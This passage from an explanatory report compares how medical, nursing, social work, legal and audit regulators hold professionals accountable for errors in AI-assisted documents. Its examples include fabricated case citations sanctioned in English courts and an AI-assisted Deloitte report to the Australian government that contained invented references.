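Other regulators take a similar position. The General Pharmaceutical Council holds pharmacists personally accountable and expects pharmacy owners to investigate whether a tool is safe and fit for purpose, according to Pharmacy Business's report on its position statement. The Medical Council of New Zealand's *Guidance on using artificial intelligence in patient care* also leaves doctors responsible for all their clinical decisions. The Nursing and Midwifery Council may go further by strengthening the wording about AI in its Code, the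 binding standards for nurses and midwives. In July 2026 it announced plans to consult on this from September to December (NMC, 2026). The new Code is due in autumn 2027, according to Clinical Services Journal's *Survey of nursing and midwifery workforce seeks views on AI and workplaces*.

Social workers in England have less specific rules. Islington Council's *Artificial intelligence (AI) in adult social care* tells staff that no statutory guidance on AI exists and that the regulator's general standards apply, including the duty to be accountable for their practice. The government issued guidance in November 2026, but it is not legally binding. At Social Work England's summit in May 2026, some participants favoured broad principles because detailed guidance would quickly go out of date. Participants also discussed whether regulators should build AI skills into continuing professional development,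 partly because over-reliance could erode social workers' existing skills.

Broad principles would last longer than rules about specific technologies, but they would not settle what a proper check involves. The Ada Lovelace Institute's interviewees disagreed about this. According to Professional Social Work Magazine, the Institute warned that social workers could face professional or legal consequences for errors that an AI tool introduced, and called for clear accountability structures. A regulator could set a minimum standard for checks without naming any technology, for instance by requiring workers to confirm every statement about risk, medication or a person's wishes.

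### Few complaints, and no known sanctions

HSJ (2026), a British health management journal, obtained the first figures on complaints about alleged inappropriate use of AI.

| Regulator | Complaints in 2025 | Complaints in 2026, to early July | Known outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Medical Council | 8 | 6 | Of the 2025 complaints, 6 closed at triage, 1 closed after investigation and 1 still under investigation |
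| Nursing and Midwifery Council | 4 | 1 | 1 went to a full investigation |

None of the outcomes in the report is a sanction. The figures do not show that clinicians rarely over-rely on AI, because a complaint requires someone to notice an error, suspect that AI was involved and blame an individual for it. The London patient learned of the false diabetes diagnosis only because a nurse questioned it. The figures also do not show how many of these complaints concerned over-reliance, and some may have been about privacy or consent.

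In one of the clearest official cases in social care, the information commissioner for the Australian state of Victoria found in 2024 that a child protection worker had used ChatGPT to help draft a court report. The report described a child's doll as evidence that the parents provided suitable toys, although the father had allegedly used it for sexual purposes. The commissioner ordered the department that employed the worker to block staff from ChatGPT and similar tools. This probably prevented some misuse, but a ban does not teach staff to check the output of the tools they are still allowed to use.

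### Why courts catch lawyers' errors

Lawyers face the most visible enforcement. In *Ayinde v Haringey*, an English case about housing, a barrister's written argument cited five cases that did not exist. The council's lawyers could not find the cases and asked for copies, but the claimant's solicitors dismissed the problem as minor. A judge ordered the barrister and the law centre that had instructed her to pay £2,000 each towards the council's costs.

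In June 2025 the High Court considered the case together with another, in which a solicitor had relied on his client's legal research. Of the 45 authorities cited in the second case, 18 did not exist. The court referred the lawyers involved to their regulators. It found the barrister's conduct serious enough to justify contempt proceedings but decided against them. It warned that future penalties could include contempt or referral to the police, and told the profession's leaders that guidance alone was not enough.

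The number of such cases has grown quickly. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions worldwide that deal with AI-invented material, and it passed 1,000 entries during 2026. Many of them involve people representing themselves, so the total is not a count of professional failures. It is also a poor measure of how often lawyers accept wrong AI output, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted documents they have filed.

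Courts catch these errors because opposing lawyers and judges have the legal training and a reason to check. An opposing lawyer can look up a citation in minutes and gains an advantage if it is false, while a judge has to read the authorities before relying on them. Both usually see the document before the court decides. Checking is part of their ordinary work, so the courts do not have to pay for a separate audit.

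A clinical note, unlike a court filing, has no opposing side looking for errors in it. The next doctor reads it to treat the patient and, if nobody recorded the consultation, may have no way to check the note against what was said. Suppose that lawyers and doctors each leave a serious AI error in 1 of every 100 documents, and that other people notice 50% of the lawyers' errors but only 2% of the doctors'. For every 10,000 documents from each profession, the public would hear about 50 failures by lawyers and two by doctors, even though both groups made errors at the same rate.

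Even in court, this informal audit works best against invented cases, which are easy to expose because they appear in no law report. If an AI tool cites a real case but slightly misstates what the judge decided, an opponent has to read the judgment closely to notice. An omitted authority is even harder to notice, unless the opponent already knows it. Lawyers therefore probably file more faulty AI text than courts sanction.

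Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that, after reasonable inquiry, its legal arguments have a proper basis. In 2023 a federal judge in Texas also required lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had checked whatever it drafted. A federal appeals court proposed a similar rule but dropped it in 2024 after objections, including that existing rules already made lawyers responsible for their filings.

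A certificate filed in court carries more weight than a tick box on a clinical note, because an opponent can prove it false. This does not mean that certificates improve checking. Lawyers kept filing invented citations after the first well-publicised sanctions, but use of AI was rising at the same time, so sanctions and certificates may have prevented many more. A health service that wanted a similar effect would need someone to look for false sign-offs, for example by comparing a random sample of signed notes with the recordings.

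### Accountancy

In June 2025 the UK's Financial Reporting Council, which regulates auditors, reviewed how the six largest audit firms approved and monitored automated tools, including those that use AI. The firms had processes for certifying a tool before use, but they did not formally monitor its effect on audit quality. They tracked staff use of the tools, often for licensing purposes, but usage figures do not show how often staff miss a tool's errors.

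The regulator also published guidance on AI in audits, which added no new legal requirements. The firm and the partner who signs an audit remain responsible for it under existing standards, whichever tools the staff used.

The best-known failure was in consultancy work, not a statutory audit. In October 2025, Deloitte agreed to repay part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a report to the Australian government on welfare compliance. The report cited academic work that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. The corrected version disclosed that the firm had used a generative AI model. An academic who knew the field noticed the false references after the government published the report. He could not have checked it if it had stayed in a department's files, as most care records do.
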